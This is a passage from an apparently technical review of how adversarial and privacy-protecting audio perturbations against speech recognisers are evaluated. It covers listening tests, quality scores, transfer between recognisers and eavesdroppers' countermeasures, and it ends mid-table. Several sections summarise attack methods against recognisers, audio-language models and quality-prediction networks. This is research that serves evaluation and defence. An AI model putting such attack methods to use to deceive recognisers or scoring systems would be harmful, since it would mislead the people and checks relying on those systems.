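Human scores also apply only to the perturbations that people heard. Recognisers have changed since 2018, and fooling a current one may take a stronger change to the audio. A low human error rate from a test on DeepSpeech is therefore weak evidence that people could understand the audio a speaker would need today.

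### How a test can make speech seem clearer than it is

If listeners hear both the original and altered versions of a sentence, the second hearing measures memory as much as intelligibility. Someone who has just heard "the meeting is at nine" will write it down correctly from a recording in which "nine" can no longer be heard. Researchers can avoid this by dividing listeners into groups and playing each group a different version of the sentence, so that each person hears it only once. Ettenhofer and colleagues gave each participant only one version in their transcription task. The AudioShield survey played clips from all five conditions to everyone, so if the conditions shared the same sentences, any transcripts from it would partly measure memory.

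Predictable sentences have a similar effect, because listeners can fill gaps from context. Suppose the sound alone lets a listener identify a share *a* of the words, and context lets them guess a share *g* of the rest. They will write down

*p = a + (1 − a) × g*

of the words correctly. With *a* at 70% and *g* at 50%, the result is 85%, so half of the damage disappears from the score. To estimate *g*, an experimenter can print the sentences with gaps and ask other people to fill them in. Jin and colleagues chose clips with "neutral and commonly used" texts to avoid bias and offence. That is a sensible precaution in a quality survey, but in a transcription test it would probably have made the speech seem clearer.

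Context helps listeners least with names and numbers. A listener may follow a conversation and still write down the wrong house number, so an evaluation should score names and numbers separately for human listeners too.

Intelligibility results also depend on who is listening. Native speakers generally understand noisy speech better than non-native speakers, and young adults tend to hear better than older ones. The AudioShield survey included only people aged 18 to 30 with normal hearing, and 72% of Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners were between 21 and 30. Calls involving older people or non-native speakers would be a harder test.

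Headphones, a quiet room and a replay button make both the perturbation and the words easier to hear, so they make an audibility test stricter and a transcription test more lenient. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' study, 64% of people used headphones and 88% were somewhere silent or mostly silent. Someone taking a call in the street hears each sentence once, over background noise, and may understand less than a transcription test suggests.

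Adding listeners doesn't make up for having few clips. If a thousand people transcribe the same five sentences, the results show very precisely how intelligible those five are, but not how the method handles a fast speaker, a strong accent or an unusual name. The analysis has to allow for variation between sentences as well as between people, because 225 transcripts from 27 people are not independent results.

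### When people are not supposed to understand

Some systems try to hide the words from everyone who hears the recording. These systems fail if listeners can understand the speech, so the test should give listeners every advantage an eavesdropper might have, including headphones, replays, predictable sentences and native fluency in the language.

One such approach is to record so little of the sound that the words are lost. Researchers who study social behaviour sometimes have people wear badges that record only low frequencies, enough to show who is talking and when. In *How Private is Low-Frequency Speech Audio in the Wild?*, Liu, Vunderink and colleagues (2024) tested whether the words are really lost. They reduced the sampling rate of recordings to between 800 and 2,000 measurements per second, and even the highest of these rates captures nothing above 1,000 hertz. They then used a neural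 network to guess the missing high frequencies, as a determined eavesdropper might.

Six people transcribed 14 clips of restored audio in a soundproof booth, with headphones, adjustable volume and unlimited replays. They did slightly worse than the recogniser Whisper did on the same kind of audio. Whisper's errors would therefore have been a fair guide to human understanding, at least for these few clips and listeners. The same inference fails for adversarial attacks, where people do much better than machines because the perturbation is designed to mislead the recogniser while keeping the speech understandable to people.

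Liu and colleagues also measured partial understanding. Listeners wrote an X for each word they could hear but not identify, so the researchers could count both the words heard and the words written down. They also recorded the longest unbroken run of words a listener wrote down, and compared different listeners' transcripts on a scale where 0 means no words in common. The table gives averages per clip for recordings from a party.

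| Sampling rate | Words perceived | Words written down | Longest run | Similarity between listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Hz | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 1,250 Hz | 12.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 Hz | 22.9 | 14.6 | 8.1 | 0.24 |

The number of words listeners write down includes words that nobody said, so it can't show leakage by itself. Agreement between listeners helps identify the words they really heard, because two people are unlikely to make the same wrong guess. At 1,250 Hz, listeners wrote down three or four words per clip but had almost none in common, which suggests that many were guesses. At 2,000 Hz, they agreed more often and wrote runs of about eight words, long enough to express a complete thought.

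Based on these figures, the researchers call 1,250 Hz a reasonable threshold for blocking most speech at a party. But in their conclusion they give 2,000 Hz for such settings, partly because software needs that much sound to detect who is speaking. The listeners' transcripts give little reason to consider 2,000 Hz private.

Two more recent papers make claims about human listeners without formally testing any. *Speech Content Privacy in Environmental Sound Recordings Using Segment-Wise Waveform Reversal* (Tailleur, Lagrange et al., 2025) describes a program meant to let colleagues listen to street recordings without overhearing passers-by. It separates the speech from the background, cuts the speech at quiet points, reverses each piece and mixes the result back in. The average WER of four recognisers rose from 9.4% to 97.9%, close to the 98.5% they got when white noise replaced the recording.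 The researchers took this as evidence that the speech was unintelligible.

People may well find the altered speech unintelligible, since reversed speech is hard to follow. But this can't be inferred from the recognisers' errors, because adversarial attacks also produce very high error rates on speech that people understand. Tailleur and colleagues describe only informal listening, which concerned sound quality. A transcription test would be simple to run. It should include people who have got used to the altered speech, since people who work with the recordings might learn to pick out words.

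A listener with audio software could also try to undo the reversal. When the researchers ran their program a second time on its own output, the WER fell to 54.9%. Shuffling the pieces as well kept the WER at 93.2% but reduced the sound quality somewhat. Both figures again come from recognisers, and people might do better or worse with the partly restored speech.

*IO-RAE* hides only selected keywords, reducing their amplitude by a factor of up to 30 and covering them with a perturbation. The method is also meant to stop human eavesdroppers, but the paper evaluates it with recogniser errors and computed audio scores. These scores cover the whole recording, most of which is meant to stay clear, so they can't show whether a person still hears the hidden words.

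The right listening test for *IO-RAE* would score only the keywords and include a second group of people who read the rest of the sentence with the keywords blanked out and try to guess them. If listeners identify the keywords no more often than these readers do, the sound gave them no extra information. Listeners may still work out the keywords from context. Someone who hears "she starts chemotherapy on Monday" with "chemotherapy" removed, followed by a question about hair loss, can probably guess the missing word.

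## Can automatic audio scores replace listeners?

Listening tests take time and money, so many papers on altered speech report scores that software calculates from the audio. Some scores measure the size of the change, some model what the ear can detect, and some predict the ratings people would give. These scores are useful for comparing versions of a single method, but they agree much less well with listeners when the recordings contain different kinds of change. None of them shows that a person understood the words.

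### The size of the change

The simplest measure is the perturbation's maximum amplitude, the most it changes any single number in the waveform. Digital audio commonly stores these numbers as integers between −32,768 and 32,767. *WaveGuard* (2021), a defence against audio attacks, lists a limit of 100 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 400 for the one by Qin and colleagues. It describes a perturbation of 500 as fairly perceptible.

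These limits ignore how loud the speech is. *Relative loudness* compares the two peaks instead:

*dB_x(v) = 20 log₁₀ (max |v| / max |x|)*

Here *x* is the speech and *v* is the perturbation. The result is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the speech. At −32 dB, the perturbation's peak is 10^(−32/20), or about 2.5%, of the speech's peak. In the tests by Neekhara and colleagues, perturbations with a maximum amplitude of 100 averaged −42 dB, which implies that the speech typically peaked at about 12,400. On a quiet recording that peaks at 1,000, the same perturbation would be at −20 dB, a tenth of the speech's peak amplitude.

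The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) compares energy, summed over all the samples:

*SNR = 10 log₁₀ (Σx² / Σv²)*

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. The formula multiplies by 10 instead of 20 because energy grows with the square of amplitude.

| SNR | Energy of speech relative to perturbation | Typical amplitude of speech relative to perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 dB | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
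| 4 dB | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 20 dB | 100 times | 10 times |
| 32 dB | about 1,600 times | 40 times |

A relative loudness of −32 dB does not imply an SNR of 32 dB. Suppose one second of speech, sampled at 16 kHz, has a peak of 1 and an average energy of 0.01 per sample. A hiss in which every sample is 0.025 or −0.025 has a relative loudness of −32 dB and an SNR of 12 dB. A click that stays at 0.025 for ten samples and is silent otherwise has the same relative loudness but an SNR of 44 dB.

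SNR also depends on how much of the recording the calculation covers. *Hearing the Unspoken* sets its limit of 20 dB within the three seconds that the attack alters. In a 12-second recording that is equally loud throughout, the speech has four times as much energy as in those three seconds, while the perturbation's energy stays the same. An attack at the 20 dB limit therefore has an SNR of 26 dB over the whole recording, which makes it seem quieter although the sound is identical.

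The researchers scaled each perturbation using the exact energy of the speech it would cover, which a live attacker can't know in advance. They estimate that using the energy of the preceding speech instead would shift the SNR by 1.3 dB in the median case and by more than 3.4 dB in a tenth of cases.

An average can also hide noise that people notice. A faint hiss may disappear under a loud vowel and become obvious in the pause that follows. *Segmental SNR* addresses this by calculating the ratio for short stretches and averaging the results. *Dompteur* (2021), a defence meant to force attackers into making audible changes, used it as a stand-in for perceived quality, then added a MUSHRA listening test because segmental SNR alone could not establish that people heard the changes.

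### When there is no separate noise to measure

SNR is calculated by subtracting the original waveform from the altered one to isolate the perturbation. This assumes that the altered recording is the original plus some added sound. If software has synthesised the speech afresh, the difference can be huge even when the two recordings sound the same.

A pure tone of 200 hertz repeats every 5 milliseconds. Delaying it by 2.5 milliseconds turns every peak into a trough, so the difference between the original and delayed recordings has twice the tone's amplitude and four times its energy. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is therefore −6 dB, as if the noise were louder than the signal, but a listener hears the same tone.

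This problem affects the whole recording when speech is given a new rhythm or intonation. In *SMACK*, Yu, Chang and colleagues present a targeted attack that resynthesises a sentence with different intonation, timing and emphasis. They reject SNR because an angry and a neutral reading of the same sentence can differ greatly sample by sample while both sound natural. AudioShield, the call-protection system described earlier, also generates a new recording, so its SNR would be of little use for comparing it with methods that add noise.

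### Modelling what the ear can detect

A *masking* model estimates when a loud sound hides a quieter one at a nearby frequency. It divides the speech into short windows and calculates how loud an added sound must be at each frequency before someone could hear it. An attack can then penalise only the part of the perturbation that exceeds this threshold.

Qin and colleagues tested masking on targeted attacks built to survive playback in a room, which need stronger perturbations. Listeners heard noise in 100% of the attacked recordings without masking, in 83% of those with masking, and in 6% of the clean ones. When they compared the two attacked versions directly, they judged the masked one less distorted 91% of the time.

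The model therefore made the change less noticeable but not inaudible. Its estimate of hearing may still have been right, because the attack had to balance masking against success and may have exceeded the masking threshold in places. Even so, researchers who use a masking model can't assume that their perturbation is inaudible. Ettenhofer and colleagues, whose attack also used masking, ran their listening study because they considered technical measures insufficient for judging audibility.

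### Predicting what listeners would say

Papers on altered speech often use three automatic scores in place of listeners. *PESQ* (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) and *NISQA* predict quality, and *STOI* (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) predicts intelligibility.

PESQ compares the altered recording with the clean original. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026) explains that PESQ first lines up the two in time and matches their levels. It then converts both into a representation modelled on hearing, measures the disturbances and turns the total into a predicted opinion score. The International Telecommunication Union standardised PESQ in 2001 for telephone systems and replaced it with POLQA in 2011, but researchers still use PESQ widely.

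STOI also needs the clean original. It splits both recordings into frequency bands and follows how the energy in each band rises and falls over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. The score is the average correlation between the two patterns:

*STOI = average over bands and stretches of corr(clean pattern, altered pattern)*

A score near 1 means the patterns match closely. Taal and colleagues developed STOI for noisy speech processed by software that strengthens some moments and frequencies and weakens others. Because STOI averages over the whole recording, a change confined to one or two consonants hardly affects the score, even if it turns "nine" into "five".

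NISQA is a neural network trained on recordings and the ratings people gave them. It predicts a rating from 1 to 5 from the altered recording alone, which makes it convenient for resynthesised speech, where the new recording no longer lines up with the original. But without the original, NISQA cannot detect wrong words, so a clear voice that says the wrong name could score well.

Several studies have compared automatic scores with people's quality ratings. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the score rises exactly in step with the ratings, and 0 means no linear relationship.

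| Recordings | Score | Correlation with quality ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Speech with slightly different noise | ESTOI, a later version of STOI | 0.87 |
| Speech with slightly different noise | PESQ | 0.45 |
| Speech with slightly different noise | STOI | 0.20 |
| Speech compressed by neural networks | PESQ | 0.89 |
| Speech picked up through the body | STOI | 0.87 |

The first three results come from *From the perspective of perceptual speech quality* (2025), which tested recordings that listeners could barely tell apart. PESQ did far better in *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (2025), where NISQA and DNSMOS, another neural network that needs no original recording, correlated only weakly with the ratings. Because PESQ's reliability depends on the recordings, a paper that uses it needs evidence that it works on speech altered in a similar way.

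In *French Listening Tests for the Assessment of Intelligibility, Quality, and Identity* (2025), which used microphones that pick up vibrations through the body, STOI predicted quality better than intelligibility, although its name stands for "short-time objective intelligibility". *Multimodal Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) warns against treating PESQ, STOI and ESTOI as interchangeable, because each rests on assumptions about the original audio, the frequency range and the kind of distortion.

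### A good STOI score with a poor PESQ score

*SceneGuard* (Sang and Liu, 2025) protects voices from cloning by mixing recordings with background noise from places such as airports, streets and parks. The words stay intact, and a small version of Whisper got only 3.6% of them wrong. The protected speech had a STOI of 0.986, well above the paper's minimum of 0.85, and a PESQ of 2.03, well below its minimum of 3.0. The paper rates the STOI result "excellent" and the PESQ result "acceptable".

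Both scores may be right, since traffic noise can make a recording unpleasant without covering the words. The low recogniser error supports this, because nobody designed the noise to fool Whisper. But there was no listening test to confirm either score.

Sang and Liu also describe the STOI of 0.986 as preserving 98.6% of intelligibility. STOI measures how well two energy patterns correlate, not the share of words that people understand. To convert it into that share, researchers have to fit a curve to listening test results.

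The choice of threshold matters too. When Sang and Liu varied the noise, STOI changed far less than the recogniser's error did.

| SNR range | STOI | Recogniser's word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 dB | 0.997 | 0.9% |
| 15 to 25 dB | 0.993 | 1.8% |
| 10 to 20 dB | 0.986 | 3.6% |
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.942 | 8.2% |

Every setting easily passes the minimum of 0.85, including one with nine times as many recognition errors as the quietest setting. The threshold therefore doesn't help in choosing between them.

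### How well the scores match ratings of altered speech

Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison for speech in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, where they wanted a measure of audio quality for attacks on systems that identify speakers. They prepared 90 altered clips, 30 each with added noise, with environmental sounds, and with changed pitch or rhythm. Thirty students rated how similar each clip was to its original on a scale from 1 to 7.

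The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with those ratings. Total size is the square root of the perturbation's summed energy. Total size and maximum amplitude should have strongly negative correlations if they are good measures, because larger changes should sound less similar.

| Change to the speech | SNR | Total size | Maximum amplitude | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.25 | −0.77 | −0.67 | 0.93 |
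| Environmental sounds | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.54 | 0.67 |
| Changed pitch or rhythm | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| All clips together | 0.04 | −0.31 | −0.41 | 0.24 |

NISQA tracked the ratings closely for added noise but poorly for changed pitch or rhythm. Its correlation with the ratings over all 90 clips was only 0.24. A researcher might reasonably use it to compare two kinds of hiss, but these results give little support for using it to compare a hiss with a change of intonation.

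Part of the problem is that the students were told to base their ratings on how similar the speakers sounded, whereas NISQA predicts how good a recording sounds. A voice shifted to a much higher pitch may sound clear but unlike the original speaker. NISQA also had an advantage on added noise, because Duan and colleagues took those clips from a dataset that they say was also used to train it.

The weak result for SNR on added noise is odd, because SNR and total size both depend on the energy of the noise, yet their correlations differ greatly. The paper also reports that ratings improved steadily as the noise got quieter. The 0.25 may therefore understate how well SNR works for plain noise. The results for changed pitch and rhythm are easier to explain, because SNR has no clear meaning for those changes.

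Duan and colleagues got the best overall agreement, 0.93, by training a new score on their own speech samples. This suggests that a score can work well across the kinds of change it was trained on, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, using music, in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. Their 200 volunteers compared original ten-second clips with altered versions. The 18,000 pairs covered six kinds of change, including added noise, shifted pitch, altered speed and compressed loudness. At least five people rated each pair for similarity. In a separate test, people heard two altered versions and chose the one closer to the original.

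SNR correlated only weakly with the similarity ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.18. The best existing measure, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the music, correlated at 0.35 with the ratings and 0.44 with the choices. A new model trained for the task reached 0.65 on the choices, still well short of close agreement.

Neither study tested finished attacks on speech recognisers. Duan and colleagues rated speech with ordinary noises or simple changes, and Liu and colleagues simulated common types of attack on music. An optimised perturbation may sound different from all of these. Still, the studies show that a single score can lose most of its value when a test mixes different kinds of change.

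### Fooling the score

Adversarial perturbations can fool a neural network that scores audio, just as they can fool a speech recogniser. *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples* (Lin, Tseng and Tsao, 2022) describes attacks on one such network, DNSMOS, using small perturbations. In one example, a perturbation at −36 dB reduced the predicted speech quality from 4.06 to 0.99, roughly from good to bad.

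To test whether people could hear such changes, 35 participants compared 30 pairs of recordings, 21 with one altered recording and nine with two identical ones. At most ten participants reported a difference in any pair. Two pairs reached that number, and one of them contained identical recordings. This suggests that the changes were hard to hear.

The paper's statistical test is less convincing. Participants gave between 8 and 17 correct answers out of 30, which the paper interprets as guessing, on the assumption that a guesser would get about 15. But someone who hears no difference may answer "identical" every time, which gives only nine correct answers. A better test would compare how often participants reported a difference in altered pairs and in identical pairs.

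For privacy attacks, the opposite error matters more, when the score stays high even though the audio has become bad. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026) produced this error in another quality predictor, UTMOS, keeping its score steady while the audio deteriorated severely, according to PESQ and the researchers' own listening. The researchers also tried to change the score without harming the audio, but 14 listeners rated those samples differently from the originals. In that test, PESQ had a correlation of 0.90 with the listeners' ratings across individual samples.

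PESQ can also fail when a system learns to maximise it. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* describes the PESQetarian, a model trained mainly to get high PESQ scores. It achieved high scores but did very badly in a listening test.

Some attacks use an automatic quality score while they build the audio, which makes that score weak evidence of quality on its own. SMACK, for example, includes NISQA in its search, and its audio averages 3.31 on NISQA in attacks against speech recognisers. Yu and colleagues also asked 168 people to transcribe and rate a small set of clips. The listeners' word error rate was 4.7% on SMACK's audio and 2.2% on the originals, and their average ratings were 3.58 and 3.77. These results support the claim that SMACK's audio is good, at least for the four SMACK clips they heard.

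### Comparing the attack with random noise

Loud noise alone can ruin a transcript, so researchers check an attack by adding random noise at the same level and measuring the recogniser's error again. The difference between the two errors is due to the perturbation's pattern rather than its loudness.

Neekhara and colleagues compared their universal perturbation with random noise of the same maximum amplitude, and the perturbation caused far more failures. The comparison may slightly favour the perturbation, because signals with equal peaks can have different energy. Random noise with values spread evenly between −100 and 100 has only a third of the energy of a perturbation that is always at one limit or the other, so the perturbation's SNR could be up to 4.8 dB lower.

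*Hearing the Unspoken* instead compared attacks with white noise of the same energy. At an SNR of 20 dB over the same three seconds, white noise left the word error rate within 0.2 percentage points of its clean value of about 2%, while the strongest attack raised it to 35.6%. Masking by noise can't explain that gap. At the same SNR, a universal perturbation raised the error rate to 17.4%, and a reimplementation of Neural Voice Camouflage, the earlier attack on live conversation, raised it to 12.2%.

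Even perturbations with equal energy may not sound equally loud. White noise spreads its energy over all frequencies, while an attack may concentrate it where speech is most vulnerable. A stricter control would be the same perturbation played backwards, which keeps its peak, energy and overall mix of frequencies but destroys the order of its sounds. If the reversed version did nearly as much damage, the perturbation's precise pattern would matter little.

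The noise control tests only the recogniser. If listeners also hear both versions, the evaluation can show whether attacked speech is easier to understand than speech with enough noise to cause the same machine error. If it is, a speaker who uses the attack instead of ordinary noise will be easier for people to understand.

### Reporting error and distortion together

An attack's distortion and the recogniser's error are clearest when plotted against each other as a curve. Readers can compare attacks at the same SNR or look up how much distortion each needs to cause a given error. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) reports SNR with POLQA and ESTOI, so readers see the energy of the change and two estimates of its effect on the sound.

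*Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) shows why the whole curve of word error rate against SNR is necessary. Its abstract describes subtle but impactful attacks with an SNR of 35 dB. At that SNR, the smallest Whisper model's word error rate rose from 5.60% to 5.66%, and the large effects came only with stronger perturbations.

The SNRs reported for Wav2Vec, which takes the waveform directly, are also inconsistent. The attack adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the step size, at every sample. Making the step ten times larger multiplies the perturbation's energy by 100, so the SNR should fall by 20 dB. The last column shows the SNRs calculated from the first published value using this rule.

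| Step size | Word error rate | Published SNR | SNR implied by step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.9% | 41.6 dB | 41.6 dB |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 32.0 dB | 21.6 dB |
| 0.03 | 31.4% | 26.0 dB | 12.0 dB |
| 0.06 | 45.4% | 21.6 dB | 6.0 dB |

Another table in the paper, on corrupting training data, gives SNRs of 21.6 dB and 6.0 dB for steps of 0.01 and 0.06, as the rule predicts. It also gives lower error rates for those steps, so the problem may not be limited to the SNR column. If the larger steps are correct, the perturbation that produced the 45.4% error had about a quarter of the speech's energy rather than under a hundredth.

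The black-box attack by Aravindhan G and colleagues uses only the recogniser's output text. It makes small random changes to the audio and keeps adjusting them to move the transcript's meaning away from the original. They counted an attack as successful once the word error rate reached 50%, and reported that every attack succeeded. In one example, "He knows them both" became "He lives in the gulf".

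The SNR in these attacks was only 1.5 to 4 dB, so the perturbation had between 40% and 71% as much energy as the speech. The paper reports no test of random noise at that level against the same recogniser, so it is unclear how much of the 50% error came from the attack's design rather than its loudness. People can often follow speech at such SNRs, so the altered audio may still be understandable, but listeners would easily notice the perturbation.

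## Do the scores hold against other recognisers and countermeasures?

An error rate under attack measures one way of altering speech against one recogniser. The same altered audio can produce a much lower error rate on a different recogniser. Speakers who want privacy seldom know which recogniser an eavesdropper uses. The eavesdropper can also try several, clean the audio before transcribing it, or train a recogniser on altered speech.

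Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, tested every pairing of five recognisers: two small versions of Whisper and three sizes of Speech2Text (S2T). They altered 500 LibriSpeech recordings with a standard attack, at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 30 dB. In the table, each row is the recogniser the perturbations were built against, and each column is the recogniser that transcribed the altered recordings. The cells show word error rate (WER), capped at 100%.

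| Built against | Whisper-tiny | Whisper-base | S2T-small | S2T-medium | S2T-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Whisper-tiny | 92.3% | 43.8% | 21.0% | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| Whisper-base | 53.5% | 82.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| S2T-small | 12.6% | 8.8% | 100% | 26.7% | 17.1% |
| S2T-medium | 13.1% | 9.7% | 39.5% | 100% | 24.0% |
| S2T-large | 18.1% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 46.7% | 100% |

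The word error rate reached 83% to 100% only when the attacker had full access to the recogniser that did the transcribing. When the attack was made on one recogniser and tested on another, the error was 17% to 54% within the same family and 9% to 21% across families. Even the small effects come from the attack, since white noise at the same level left every recogniser within 0.2 percentage points of its clean error, but getting 9% of the words wrong is not enough to protect a speaker.

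Transfer between two models can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Perturbations built against S2T-large caused an error of 49.7% on S2T-small, while those built against S2T-small caused only 17.1% on S2T-large. The attack that does the most damage to the model it was built against doesn't always do the most damage to other models. Gao and colleagues' method, which changes only the stretches that contain speech, did less damage than the standard attack on S2T-large (84% against 100%), but twice as much when they played the same S2T-large perturbations to Whisper-tiny (36% against 18%).

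### Which recognisers are alike

Adversarial perturbations transfer better between recognisers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested two such versions of Wav2Vec2. Perturbations built against either one caused a WER of 80% to 84% on the other, at an SNR of 25 dB. When the two recognisers had different architectures, the same attack caused a WER of 14% in one case and 34% in another.

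They also built perturbations against the shared starting network alone, without using any transcripts. At 20 dB, these caused a WER of 96.4% on one model built from that network but 9.95% on a larger Wav2Vec2 that was not. A report of "transfer to Wav2Vec2" could refer to either result. The strong transfer that Nafez and colleagues found was also between closely related models.

The universal perturbation by Neekhara and colleagues already transferred poorly in 2019, succeeding far less often on a WaveNet recogniser than on DeepSpeech. The gap in success rate narrowed as the perturbation got louder, from 49 percentage points at −36 dB to 25 at −30 dB. Some of the gain on WaveNet may come from loudness alone, and testing that recogniser with random noise would show whether it does.

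In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), the attack on live speech, built against Wav2Vec2, caused a WER of 35.6% on that model and up to 19% on HuBERT, a related recogniser. When the researchers built the perturbations against HuBERT instead, the WER was 21% on HuBERT and 12% on Wav2Vec2. On Whisper-small, all four versions of the attack they tried left the WER within about 1.5 percentage points of the 4% measured on clean speech. The researchers suggest that Whisper resists the attack because its decoder can use the surrounding words to override damaged sounds, because the model was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, and because it receives a frequency analysis of the sound, while the other two receive the waveform.

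They conclude that perturbations do not transfer between these two types of recogniser. Theirs did not, but Liao and colleagues, also in 2026, achieved transfer in the opposite direction. They built altered speech against Whisper-small and got a WER of 39.8% on a version of HuBERT and 42.1% on a version of Wav2Vec2. Their method has an easier task, because it works on a finished recording, takes about ten seconds per utterance and resynthesises the whole voice. A poor transfer result for one attack therefore doesn't show that the second recogniser is safe from others.

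### Tests on the newest systems

Many current recognisers use a front end to turn sound into features or discrete tokens for a large language model. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attack this stage. They alter the audio so that its internal representation moves away from that of the clean speech in four front ends at once. They tested the attack on nine recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR, VibeVoice-ASR and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, and on four audio-language models, including Qwen3-Omni and Gemini-3-Flash. They report strong transfer to these systems, so newer recognisers are not necessarily immune. The attack needs the finished recording and 500 rounds of adjustment, so it cannot be used on live calls.

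The attack raised the WER of HuBERT, one of the four front ends used to build it, to 192.8%. In the controls, random noise of equal energy produced a WER of 9.8%, and the same perturbation shifted in time produced 13.9%. The damage therefore depends on how the perturbation lines up with the speech, not on its loudness or overall mix of frequencies.

Zhang and colleagues also count how many of a front end's tokens change, but this score is much less useful because most tokens can change while the recogniser still gets most words right. Their attack changed 99.9% of the tokens in one front end. Random noise of equal energy changed 56.1%, yet HuBERT's error under that noise was below 10%.

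An audio-language model's output depends on its instruction as well as on the sound. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes an untargeted attack on Qwen2-Audio, with the model instructed to generate only an English transcript. An eavesdropper could instead ask the same model who is speaking about what, or whether anyone mentions a hospital. The error rate therefore depends on the attack, the model and the instruction, and a high WER for transcription doesn't establish that the model would fail at an easier question.

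### Cleaning the audio first

An eavesdropper who notices that the transcripts make no sense may try to remove the perturbation. Jin and colleagues tested AudioShield against two simple filters. *Smoothing* replaces each number in the waveform with the average of that number and its neighbours. *Downsampling* removes the highest frequencies.

| Service | No filter | Lowest success with a filter | Highest success with a filter |
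|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 90.6% | 88.6% | 91.0% |
| Amazon | 77.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| iFlytek | 80.1% | 74.5% | 81.7% |
| Alibaba | 81.1% | 77.4% | 86.1% |

The filters barely helped the eavesdropper, and on Amazon they made the transcripts worse. Perhaps Amazon's service transcribes all filtered audio poorly. Error rates for clips without the attack, put through the same filters, would show whether it does.

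These tests were easy for AudioShield to pass. The widest smoothing window covers less than half a millisecond at 16,000 samples per second, so it mainly removes faint, high-pitched noise. AudioShield changes the speech sounds instead of adding noise, so there was little reason to expect a filter to undo those changes.

Jin and colleagues then assumed an eavesdropper who knows how AudioShield works and passes the protected speech through the same autoencoder to try to remove the change. They tested the autoencoder alone, with smoothing of the compressed code, and with random noise added to the code. The WER was between 101% and 106% each time, and people could no longer understand the audio. This is better evidence than the filters provide, but only against eavesdroppers who use these three methods. Because all three made the speech unintelligible, the tests don't show what an eavesdropper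 could recover with a method that preserved it.

This kind of damage is a common problem for eavesdroppers. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) studies how to hide a speaker's identity from an opponent who tries to strip out the perturbation and recognise the voice. Most of the cleaning methods weakened the perturbation but added distortions that made the voice harder to recognise. The more capable methods also need a lot of computing, which is a much bigger obstacle to intercepting millions of calls than to transcribing one.

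Chiquier and colleagues tested Neural Voice Camouflage against a stronger cleaning method, a neural network trained to remove background noise, which they put in front of DeepSpeech. They also tested the attack on a version of DeepSpeech that they had trained further on a mixture of clean and attacked speech.

| Eavesdropper's system | WER, clean | WER, loud white noise | WER, Neural Voice Camouflage |
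|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 11.3% | 47.1% | 80.2% |
| DeepSpeech with noise removal | 12.1% | 12.2% | 47.0% |
| DeepSpeech trained on attacked speech | 18.7% | 19.3% | 52.5% |

The noise remover cancelled the white noise almost completely, so white noise would have given a speaker almost no protection. Neural Voice Camouflage kept more of its effect, but Chiquier and colleagues measured the 47.0% after retraining their system against this exact noise remover. A speaker who did not know which noise remover the eavesdropper used could not do that, and would probably get a lower figure.

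It is unclear whether the 52.5% has the same advantage. They say in the method description that they retrained their system against the hardened recogniser, but in the discussion of the results they say they did not. If they did retrain it, both figures are for a speaker who knows the eavesdropper's countermeasure in advance.

### Retraining on altered speech

An eavesdropper's most natural countermeasure is to retrain a recogniser on protected speech, because the speaker's software can supply the training data. Anyone with a copy can run it on a public collection of transcribed speech and get as many altered recordings as they like, each with its correct transcript. Jin and colleagues have published AudioShield's code, but they did not test it against a recogniser retrained on protected speech, so its resistance to retraining is unknown.

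Results for other attacks suggest that retraining can remove most of the error an attack adds. When Nafez and colleagues retrained their recognisers on perturbed speech, the average WER under attack fell from 92.6% to 27.8%, which removed about 85% of the added error.

The choice of training examples made a large difference. The usual method keeps generating new perturbations against the recogniser as it learns, so that it becomes resistant to perturbations in every direction. Nafez and colleagues got better results by training on perturbations built against the public recogniser that the attacker was using, since those were the ones the attacker would use. Chiquier and colleagues trained DeepSpeech on perturbations from a standard attack rather than their own, which may be why it still got half the words wrong. If the attacker used a universal perturbation, or a small set of them, the recogniser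 would have even fewer perturbations to resist.

The speaker can respond to the retraining. Nafez and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about it, applies the same procedure to their own recogniser and builds perturbations against that. These perturbations transferred well to a recogniser with only part of the researchers' defence, and the researchers had to add another kind of training example to resist them. An evaluation should therefore state whether the speaker or the eavesdropper adapted last, because an error rate measured before the eavesdropper responds does not show how well the attack works afterwards.

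Liao and colleagues compared several attacks on Whisper-small with and without defences. They designed all the altered audio to attack the undefended version. The table shows the WER on LibriSpeech for four versions of Whisper-small, each retrained in a different way, and for two cleaning methods, WaveGuard and AudioPure.

| Attack | No defence | Retrained | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
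| None | 4.8% | 5.7% to 5.9% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
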